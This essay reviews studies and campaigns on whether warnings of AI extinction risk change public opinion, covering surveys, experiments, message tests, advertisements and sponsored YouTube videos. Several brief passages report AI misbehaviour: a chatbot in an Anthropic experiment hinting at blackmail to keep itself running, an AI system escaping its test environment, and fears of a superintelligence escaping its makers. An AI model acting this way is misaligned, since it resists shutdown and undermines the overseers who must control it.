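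The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes an April 2023 follow-up that tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article "The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down" raised the mean estimate by 11 points. A milder Time article and one from Fox News each raised it by about four. With 50 people per item, chance could explain much of this variation. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, but a video from Fox News, one of the least trusted sources, had about the same effect as material from The Economist, one of the most trusted.

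One of the Observatory's measures would probably have shown an effect whatever people had read. The Observatory asked participants to name events that could cause human extinction and counted them as more aware if AI entered their list or moved up it. By that measure, 40% became more aware in the first study. But it grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who left it in place. People's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice, so a measure that counts only upward changes will show an increase even if the reading had no effect. If Kestin and Soares had used this rule, they would have reported the 29 people who raised their estimates but not the six who lowered them.

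The April 2023 surveys also asked about policy. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, support for a six-month pause by AI laboratories rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused rose from 22% to 35%. These are large shifts, but several of the items shown to respondents were arguments for a pause. CNN's clip showed Stuart Russell explaining why AI experiments must be paused, and CNBC's showed Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, calling for a six-month pause. Those two surveys ended with the highest support, at 54%. Viewers may have supported a pause because they had come to fear extinction, or because they agreed with a professor who had just recommended one.

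Commenting on both studies, one reader warned that users of Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and well educated. He also doubted whether 300 people were enough. The Observatory replied, correctly, that a small sample can detect a big change. A larger sample would have measured the combined effect of persuasion and politeness more precisely, but without a comparison group it could not have separated the two.

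### "Did this change your mind?"

One of the smallest studies produced the most impressive results. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One described experts' fears, another explained how an AI might follow its instructions too literally, a third used an analogy to introduce superintelligence, and the last told a story about people gradually losing control. After spending an average of three minutes on the material, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

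Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, whom he thanks for putting up with months of conversation about AI risk. They almost certainly knew what answer he hoped for. A larger problem is that Wilson did not measure any of the 100 participants' concern before the reading, but instead asked them afterwards how the reading had changed it.

*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows that people are bad at answering survey questions about whether something changed their opinion. In 2017 a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. The allegations probably didn't win him that much support. Graham and Coppock think these voters were saying they supported him anyway. When a survey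 asks how an opinion has changed, many respondents state the opinion instead.

Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomised experiments, which measured the actual effect of a piece of information by comparing people who had received it with people who hadn't. The self-reports got the direction wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, meaning that people said their opinions had moved one way when the information had, on average, moved people the other. The *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change that count. A different question, which asks people for their opinion now and then for the opinion they think they would have held without the information, got the direction wrong in only three of 20.

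Question wording can make a big difference to the totals. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people said a new COVID variant had made them more concerned about the disease when asked directly, compared with 17% when asked the two-step question.

So some of Wilson's 79% were probably already worried about AI and said so, but we don't know how many. Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect on concern, measured by Cohen's *f*, but here that statistic compares the four texts with one another. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount, so it doesn't show how much the reading changed people. The differences between the texts were also small enough to be chance, so the study can't show which one worked best. Wilson calls it a pilot and hopes to run larger studies.

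### Experiments with a comparison group

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers choose at random who sees the argument. The people who see it and the people who don't then start out alike on average, and anything that affects both groups cancels out when they are compared.

The largest of these is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three experiments on 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They too recruited through Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, presenting AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent,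 the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Five headlines are much less exposure to the argument than an hour with Soares, so a small effect is not surprising. The five-point results still show that the argument can shift belief in a study with a control group.

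Arguments about extinction may shift views on policy too. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI catastrophes caused by misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceptions of extinction risk the most. Nine percent of its readers chose the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest was a third of the control group's.

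All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the frightening one increased support for a six-month pause the most. The articles had small effects on people's intentions to read more about the risks or talk about them, and getting people to act on such intentions is harder. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Johanna also urges caution about the results of the article study, because it was a first study of this kind and tested too many things without firm hypotheses. With only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could explain why one did better.

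Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts either readings on AI safety or an unrelated baseline article. The safety group leaned slightly towards more concern, but there was no clear effect. That fits the Harvard results, where the people who said they knew the most changed their views the least.

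A control group that reads nothing doesn't remove demand effects, though. Someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity can guess the purpose of the next question more easily than someone who has read nothing. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving the control group a dummy pill. The equivalent here is a text that only looks like an argument for extinction risk.

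AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested this in polls of about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the largest poll. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and estimated it again. The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. A typical one presents the usual case about highly capable AI systems with the wrong goals in a few short steps.

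In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The real arguments raised estimates by 1.3 points on average, far less than the Observatory's 6.8 or Harvard's 6.4. The dummy argument claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though only two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. Part of the 1.3 points may therefore be a response to how the arguments were introduced.

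This result warrants caution. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. Some answers were baffling. One person rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Estimates also depended on whether people entered them with a slider, a text box or buttons, and such variation can easily obscure a difference of 1.3 points.

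The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments, which is awkward for campaigners who put Hinton and Bengio at the top of their letters. One reader of the report suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts saw, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who had just guessed 24% would have a reason to lower their estimate after reading that experts worry about 5%. If that is right, the low number made the argument fail, and the same experts might persuade people without it.

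Newer trials have not yet filled the gap. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment on 1,500 people in which the control group watches a short economics video instead of one about AI. The design is good, but it tests messages about jobs rather than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting their data more than a year before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, and two years before the incidents of summer 2026. The same headlines might persuade more people now that the danger sounds less far-fetched, or fewer if most of those they could persuade have already heard the message.

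### When people hear the other side

In AI Impacts' first poll, people said they found the arguments fairly compelling but then lowered their estimates of the risk. This puzzled the researchers, who eventually suspected the counterarguments they had printed under each argument. Under the argument about AI systems with their own goals, for instance, participants read that it was unclear whether AI would tend to have bad goals. With counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

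Only 40 people saw the counterarguments. If people whose views changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as lopsided as 21 to seven would occur about once in 80 tries, so the fall is probably real. Its cause is less certain, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, and the rounds may have differed in other ways.

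Even so, the result matters for almost every other study described here. Wilson's readers and the people shown Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines saw only one side, while the public hears both Yudkowsky and people who think he is talking nonsense. If a sentence or two of objection can cancel or reverse the effect of an argument, then tests of one-sided messages exaggerate what a campaign can achieve once its opponents reply.

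At Harvard, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for half an hour and estimates still went up, which offers campaigners some comfort. But Soares was there to answer, which the texts in AI Impacts' poll could not do. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, to see whether the effect flips back. The experiment would be cheap and useful, since campaigners can answer objections in a debate, as Soares could, but not when their article appears beside a hostile one.

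### A month later

Nearly all these studies measured people's views within minutes or hours of the argument. The Observatory, citing earlier research, says that about half of such effects tend to last, but it did not follow up with its own participants.

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016) describes an experiment on more than 3,000 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. The last digit of their date of birth determined which of five essays they read. Four were about the dangers of AI, and the fifth, a placebo, asked whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, about 6% of the scale's length and similar to what Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines eight years later. Readers of the AI essays were significantly more concerned than the placebo group, and none of the four essays was clearly more persuasive than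 the others.

Alexander worried about demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the experimenter wants. He therefore asked only half of them for their views beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier answer to adjust. Both halves gave similar answers at the end, which is somewhat reassuring. But a commenter objected that readers could still tell which essays were meant to alarm them, and wondered whether the experiment would work for "someone less beloved" than Alexander.

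After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained, which is more than one might expect from a single essay, and readers of all four AI essays were still more concerned than the placebo group. But 1,280 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey did not take the second, and people the essays annoyed or bored may have been the most likely to drop out. The participants also followed a blog that often discussed AI, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate, so they may have run into reminders every week. Nobody has tested how much of an essay would be retained by someone like Denise, who might go a month without hearing the subject mentioned.

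A public campaign repeats its message, which might offset the fading. The Observatory's surveys offer weak evidence of this. They asked people to name possible causes of human extinction before showing them anything. In December 2022, about 7% mentioned AI. By April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT, 12% did, still a small minority. The first group included Dutch respondents and the second was entirely American, so part of the rise may reflect who took the survey.

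## Do other warnings move people more than extinction does?

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they tend to pick the ones about jobs and children and put extinction last. That ranking is useful for writing advertisements, but it doesn't show that a warning about jobs would get more people to act, and the main study on the subject contains some evidence that it wouldn't.

Trippenbach and colleagues ran that study for their November 2025 paper, which urges campaigners to talk about everyday harms instead of catastrophe. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The authors accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that saying so doesn't mobilise anyone.

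### Eighteen messages

In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. A message's score rises when people choose it as the most compelling and falls when they choose it as the least, so a score of zero means that the two roughly cancel out.

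This method, called maximum difference scaling, is a kind of forced choice, so nobody could be equally keen on everything.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
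| Inequality | More often chosen as worst than as best | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as worst than as best | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Ages 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by putting extinction last "across all demographics". Most groups ranked it last or second to last, but the youngest adults ranked it higher.

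Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. In the mental health category, one message about an AI therapist who left the user doubting what was real lowered the average, while the other two averaged about zero. One clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that messages about jobs and children did well in every framing, so the subject seems to matter more than the wording.

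The gaps between the themes are harder to interpret than the order, because the scores are purely relative. A town where everybody would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could produce the same scores as a town where nobody would sign after reading any of them, as long as people in both towns had the same preferences among the messages.

So the study measured which messages people prefer when they have action in mind, which is slightly more than approval but much less than mobilisation. Nobody in the study signed a petition or wrote to a legislator, and there was no control group that went without the messages. Graham and Coppock found that people are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and people may be no better at predicting what will make them act.

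In the focus groups behind the paper, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The threat to jobs, the theme with the highest score, may therefore be one that people deal with privately.

The extinction warning also looks less hopeless when people don't have to rank it against others. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing several polls, also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. In polling that the Future of Life Institute published in early 2026, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Those were agree-or-disagree questions,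 which inflate support for any proposal, and a person can want humans in control without fearing extinction. Still, a message can move people even when it does worse than others in a comparison, as it did with the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled.

The paper's only evidence about behaviour comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, but they started from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, sharply increased searches about AI and suicide. That fits the idea that a concrete harm gets people interested in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search traffic is volatile and doesn't predict lasting engagement.

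### Why extinction might lose

They propose three causes, all borrowed from psychology, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three is at work in messages about AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their mortality cling to what they already believe and dismiss the reminder. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches attention but then leads most listeners to dismiss it.

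Research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by frightening people, gives this idea little support. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments, mostly about health, on 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a frightening message moved towards its recommendations by 0.29 standard deviations more than people in comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This put the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. Messages mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples. The analysis tested three predictions from terror management theory about those messages and found no support for any of them.

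When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals barely overlap, and a direct test would probably have found a difference. Mentioning death may well weaken a message. The effect was still positive, though, which doesn't suggest that most people dismissed it. The experiments can't rule out that people would avoid such messages if they could, since participants had to look at them and a television viewer can change the channel.

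The second proposed cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. Someone who expects it to gain one hour every six months would predict 11-hour tasks after five years. Doubling leads to 1,024-hour tasks, about half a working year. A person who makes this mistake will find a story about AI rapidly improving itself far-fetched.

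The bias is real, but it explains the ranking poorly. Fear of losing a job to AI also depends on expecting the technology to improve, since American unemployment was only 4.2% when Trippenbach and colleagues were writing. If poor intuition for growth weakened the messages about extinction, it should have weakened the messages about jobs too.

The third cause, the lack of any link to the listener's own life, fits the results best. People remember and engage with information more readily when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and although "everyone dies" includes the listener, it doesn't connect the danger to her daily life. Fear-appeal research also suggests that a personal link matters. Messages that stressed both how bad a danger was and that the recipient was personally at risk had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only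 how bad it was, although these intervals overlap too.

Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film showing a nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They answer that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a fair defence of the third cause, but the film undermines the first, because it was about mass death and people watched it.

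Their own survey also complicates the third cause. The World Guardians, one of the two groups they consider easiest to mobilise, worry about climate change and future generations but feel fairly safe at work. Some people evidently do act on dangers outside their own lives. Personal stories also have limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write scenarios about how distant policy risks might affect them. It cites earlier findings that stories focused too closely on individual cases may not change attitudes towards systems. A parent who reads about one boy and one chatbot may blame that chatbot's maker and want nothing done about the rest of the industry.

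### Something to do about it

A frightened person needs something to do, and this may be the biggest practical difficulty, though none of the three causes covers it. Fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis had an effect of 0.43 when they told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work. Without such a statement, the messages still worked, but the effect was about half as large, at 0.21. This comparison is between different experiments, so something else about the more hopeful messages may account for part of the gap.

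Someone who hears a warning about measles can get vaccinated and has good reason to think it will help. Signing a petition is an easy response to the warning that superintelligence may kill everyone, but it is much harder for a campaigner to honestly promise that it will work. More than 31,000 people signed the 2023 letter, and no laboratory paused.

Warnings about job loss and harm to children may appeal partly because the remedies are more obvious. A worker can retrain, and a parent can delete an app. But people who have taken these steps may feel less need for a law. Individuals can't protect themselves from extinction, so anyone who comes to fear it can only turn to politics. A test that compares messages would miss this advantage of the extinction warning.

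Making the warning more frightening probably won't help. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Asking for a single action, such as a signature, might work better than asking people to stay active in a movement, since fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off behaviour as for repeated behaviour.

### Protect What's Human

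The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, but four months later it funded advertisements with a different message. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that they would run in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina from 9 February. News reports called it an $8 million campaign, though the announcement said only that the institute "could spend up to" that amount. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site.

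The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers in wheat fields, carpenters at work and parents talking to their children. In one, quoted by Combs in *Protect what's human*, the narrator wonders whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with a request to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. The launch announcement discusses jobs, children and family life but doesn't mention extinction.

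The Future of Life Institute's leaders have not changed their minds about the larger danger. ControlAI, which openly warns of extinction in its own campaign, quotes the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that no threat to humanity is more urgent than uncontrolled AI. He also told the news outlet Cardinal & Pine that AI poses risks "to the human race as a whole". The institute warns of "increasingly powerful and uncontrollable AI systems" on its *Protect what's human* page, where people can sign up for alerts. Viewers can quickly find the institute's main worry if they look it up, but most people don't look up who sponsors an advertisement.

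### Should the advertisements mention extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with people's existing worries. They argue that politicians will not take on a powerful industry over an issue that voters rank near the bottom, so campaigners first have to make AI matter to voters. Anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could then lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They offer environmentalism, which grew out of separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy, as an analogy rather than a prediction.

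Campaigners who take this approach can also recruit people who would never join a movement about extinction. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok videos about work and AI have an audience that is about 70% women, said many people are starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way" from those in San Francisco.

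Nate Soares takes the opposite view in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and learn to treat the fear as shameful too, but listen more seriously when the speaker treats the danger as an obvious, serious threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, told content creators in Berkeley that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they want to hear more.

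People's curiosity in a bar is weak evidence that they would support a treaty. One reader of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggested that Soares had mostly rediscovered the value of confidence. If so, a speaker who talked about jobs with the same confidence might do just as well. But Soares's advice also has a justification that doesn't depend on persuasion, which is that people deserve to know why someone is asking for their support.

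Suppose Denise sees "Hands" while visiting her sister in Michigan. She likes the advertisement and Aguirre's argument that AI companies should have to test their products as drug companies do, which she already believed. She emails her sister's state senator. Nothing in the advertisement was false, and Aguirre does seem to care about jobs and children. Yet she has supported an organisation that wants superintelligence prohibited. She opposes a prohibition, and nobody told her the organisation wants one. The institute could answer that she supported only the rule she read about and is free to oppose the next one. That answer is good enough for a single email, but it is weaker if the institute later counts her as part of a movement for a prohibition.

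The more serious objection is that voters who want children protected may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns could stall at parental controls and content warnings that "pacify public concern". Even the testing that Aguirre calls the bare minimum would happen before a company deploys a system, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence could escape while its makers are still building it. That is presumably why their draft treaty restricts training, a measure that a supporter won over by "Hands" has no reason to ask for.

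The defenders' best reply is that candour about extinction has not produced such a treaty either. A regulator created to protect teenagers would at least have staff, legal powers and access to the laboratories, which a later government could use for something more ambitious. That is plausible, but someone would eventually have to explain why the more ambitious measures were needed.

Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about extinction and warning about other harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated a script moment by moment. The most successful version began with worries people already had about jobs, children and privacy, moved on to a recent case of an AI system escaping its test environment, then raised the possibility of catastrophe, and finished with specific rules. Engagious doesn't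 say how many people took part or who paid for the tests, and the participants had agreed to sit through the whole script, which people who see a 60-second advertisement haven't.

The participants also supported all six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign for incident reporting or an emergency off switch does not need the argument about extinction. But the six rules did not include a ban on superintelligence, and the focus groups provide no evidence that people would support one without first hearing why anyone thinks it is necessary.

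## What have sponsored videos and online commentators achieved?

Campaigners have bought a large audience on YouTube, but nobody has shown how many viewers changed their minds. The most useful figures are counts of emails that viewers sent to legislators. They suggest that a small audience given one simple task can do more than a huge audience given a general warning.

The best-known case is *We've Lost Control of AI*, an October 2025 episode of the popular science series SciShow that the campaign group ControlAI paid for. Hank Green, who presented it, has made videos for nearly 20 years and has about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube channels, according to Fortune (2026). Around the same time, he released an hour-long interview with Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his personal channel. He describes that interview as unsponsored.

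### 1.8 million views

ControlAI's sponsored videos clearly brought the subject of AI danger to a large audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the SciShow episode drew about 1.8 million views. Another paid collaboration reached 1.6 million, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told the newspaper that the public has a "massive awareness gap" and gets much of its information from creators.

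Green recommended ControlAI at the end of the episode, and the video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for the group's tools for contacting politicians. ControlAI's published totals don't show how many SciShow viewers did so. Andrea Miotti (2026), summarizing the group's results, reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. During that period ControlAI worked with creators on 14 videos and also ran its own public campaign.

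Those totals put a rough upper limit on the episode's effect. If all 30,000 people had come from SciShow, they would amount to about 1.7% of its views. The real share must be lower, because other videos sent people to the same tools. That is still a reasonable result for a single video, since writing to a politician means much more than telling a pollster you are worried. But some of those people were probably already convinced before they watched.

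### The missing word

Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, replied to the episode, as did the essay *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) on fromjason.xyz. Both accuse Green of helping the AI industry while appearing to warn about it.

The essay's most specific complaint is about how Green quotes the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023. According to the essay, he reads it almost word for word but leaves out "extinction". Without that word, the sentence is about AI risk in general, which could mean fraud or lost jobs, and hardly anyone would refuse to sign it. The essay adds that the video's description doesn't use the word either, while the ControlAI page it links to uses it three times.

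If the essay describes the episode correctly, a paid video misquoted its main expert evidence. The essayist wonders whether Green wanted to spare his viewers anxiety, to send them to ControlAI without provoking too many questions, or to avoid embarrassment. Green later told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", which would fit the embarrassment explanation, but he didn't connect that view to the omission. The omission also seems at odds with ControlAI's own approach, since Miotti says the group tells lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words".

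It also fits poorly with the essay's larger argument. The essayist accuses Green of telling his audience ghost stories about the end of humanity, but the passage cited as evidence is one from which Green apparently removed that idea.

### Which laureates signed what

Green described the 2023 statement as "signed by Nobel Prize winners, scientists, and even AI company CEOs". The essay, drawing on Brown, says that the laureates had signed a different document, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and that Green mixed up the two.

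| | Statement on AI Risk | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 May 2023 | 22 September 2025 |
| Dangers named | Extinction, with pandemics and nuclear war as comparisons | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, security threats, mass unemployment, human rights violations, weakening human control |
| Request | Make reducing the risk a global priority | An international agreement on limits for AI by the end of 2026 |
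| Nobel laureates | Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis | Ten at launch, including Hinton |
| Signatories from AI companies | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, among others |

Green's description is accurate, but only just. Hinton and Hassabis both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, more than a year after they signed. Brown's list of sources for a follow-up video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, names Hinton as a signatory of both documents but doesn't mention Hassabis, which makes Green's plural look like a mistake.

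The Red Lines call came out more than two years after the Center for AI Safety's statement, so the essay is wrong to treat the call as "the original document" from which the Center dropped the awkward details. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reports the call's launch at the United Nations, with more than 200 prominent supporters.

At least 20 people signed both documents, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, so the two don't come from rival camps. The Center for AI Safety and PauseAI also signed the Red Lines call as organisations. The essay is right that the call never uses the word "extinction". But it quotes the sentence about disinformation and unemployment and not the next paragraph, which warns that people will find it "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control" over AI.

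Part of Brown's complaint still holds. A viewer who heard only the 2023 sentence would not learn that a larger group of laureates had recently signed a warning about mass unemployment, disinformation and the manipulation of children. An episode about what experts fear could easily have cited both.

Brown also objects to how the episode handled the science. He disputes its comparison between AI and nuclear technology, and notes that the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were switched off in a company test the episode described. Researchers have good reason to do this, because they want to know what the model could do if its protections failed. But a viewer who doesn't know the safeguards were off may think the chatbot on her phone behaves the same way.

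### Who paid, and what they want

The essayist objects that an ordinary sponsor buys a break in a video the creator wanted to make anyway, whereas in Green's case "the video itself is the advertisement". The essayist doesn't accuse Green of hiding ControlAI's money. The distinction is fair, because a viewer can skip a mattress company's message and still trust the astronomy around it, but when the sponsor's cause is the subject of the episode, she can't tell which parts Green would have included unpaid.

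Brown says that ControlAI approached him about working together and that, after looking into the group, he felt it was acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". This is hard to believe given ControlAI's public demands. The group says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global prohibition on superintelligence, which several leading companies say they want to build. Whether frightening claims about AI make its developers look more impressive is a separate question, and it applies to unpaid warnings too. Brown also claims in his essay, without citing a source, that ControlAI is lobbying for a licensing system that would eliminate open-source models.

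ControlAI has a connection to an AI company, though not one the critics mention. Connor Leahy, who now directs ControlAI's American work, signed the 2023 statement as chief executive of Conjecture, a small London AI start-up, and Miotti signed as its head of strategy, according to the Center for AI Safety. The connection is worth disclosing, but it doesn't mean that ControlAI speaks for OpenAI or Google.

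The essay calls ControlAI's funding opaque, "as far as I can tell". The donors it names, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, appear in a passage about the Center for AI Safety and lobbying. The Inquirer reports that both were early investors in Anthropic. This conflict of interest is better documented than anything the critics found on ControlAI, but it concerns a different organisation.

Brown thinks the videos serve the AI industry, but groups funded by part of that industry criticise the safety campaigners behind them. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump have given money to super PACs, American political funds that can spend without limit. The Inquirer reports that these super PACs call the campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, a competitor of Meta and OpenAI.

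Green responded to the criticism by saying that he wants to show his audience a range of opinion. He told the Inquirer that his recent unsponsored interviews had included critics of AI company hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and one of the book's authors, and that he takes all of their views seriously. This is a reasonable defence of his output over several months, but a weaker defence of the SciShow episode, because many people who watched it will never have visited his personal channel. Viewers deciding how much weight to give the extinction warning would also want to know that Green, who was paid to present it, has doubts about it.

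A campaign that relies on a presenter's reputation can lose influence if that reputation is damaged. In the summer of 2026 some fans heard Green say "I appreciate the pushback" in a video and suspected that a chatbot had written the script. He said the line was his own, but admitted that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT for research and apologised, according to Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*. Joe Hanson, who presents science programmes for the American broadcaster PBS, told the magazine that trust is "our currency". Nothing connects the affair to the ControlAI episode, which came out the year before, but anyone persuaded mainly because Green seemed careful now has a reason to reconsider.

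Brown and the essayist may have changed minds too, but there is no good measure of that either. In AI Impacts' first poll, counterarguments did seem to lower readers' estimates of the risk. It is harder for Brown's rebuttals to do the same, because they are in separate videos on a separate channel, and many people who saw the SciShow episode will never have come across them.

### Fellowships, accelerators and a film

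The SciShow episode was part of a broader effort. For eight weeks, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. At least 60% of what they posted in those weeks had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the accelerator's application form.

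Some of the videos have been very popular. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, although we can't tell from this how many people went on to see the film. Jeffrey Ladish, who appears prominently in the trailer, was also in a viral video with Sanders. According to the Inquirer, safety advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers.

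Drew Spartz runs a YouTube channel called Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. One of his videos covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to keep itself running. Few people watched it at first. Spartz then found another detail deep in Anthropic's paper that gave him some basis for changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The story shows how strongly YouTube encourages creators to lead with the most frightening detail.

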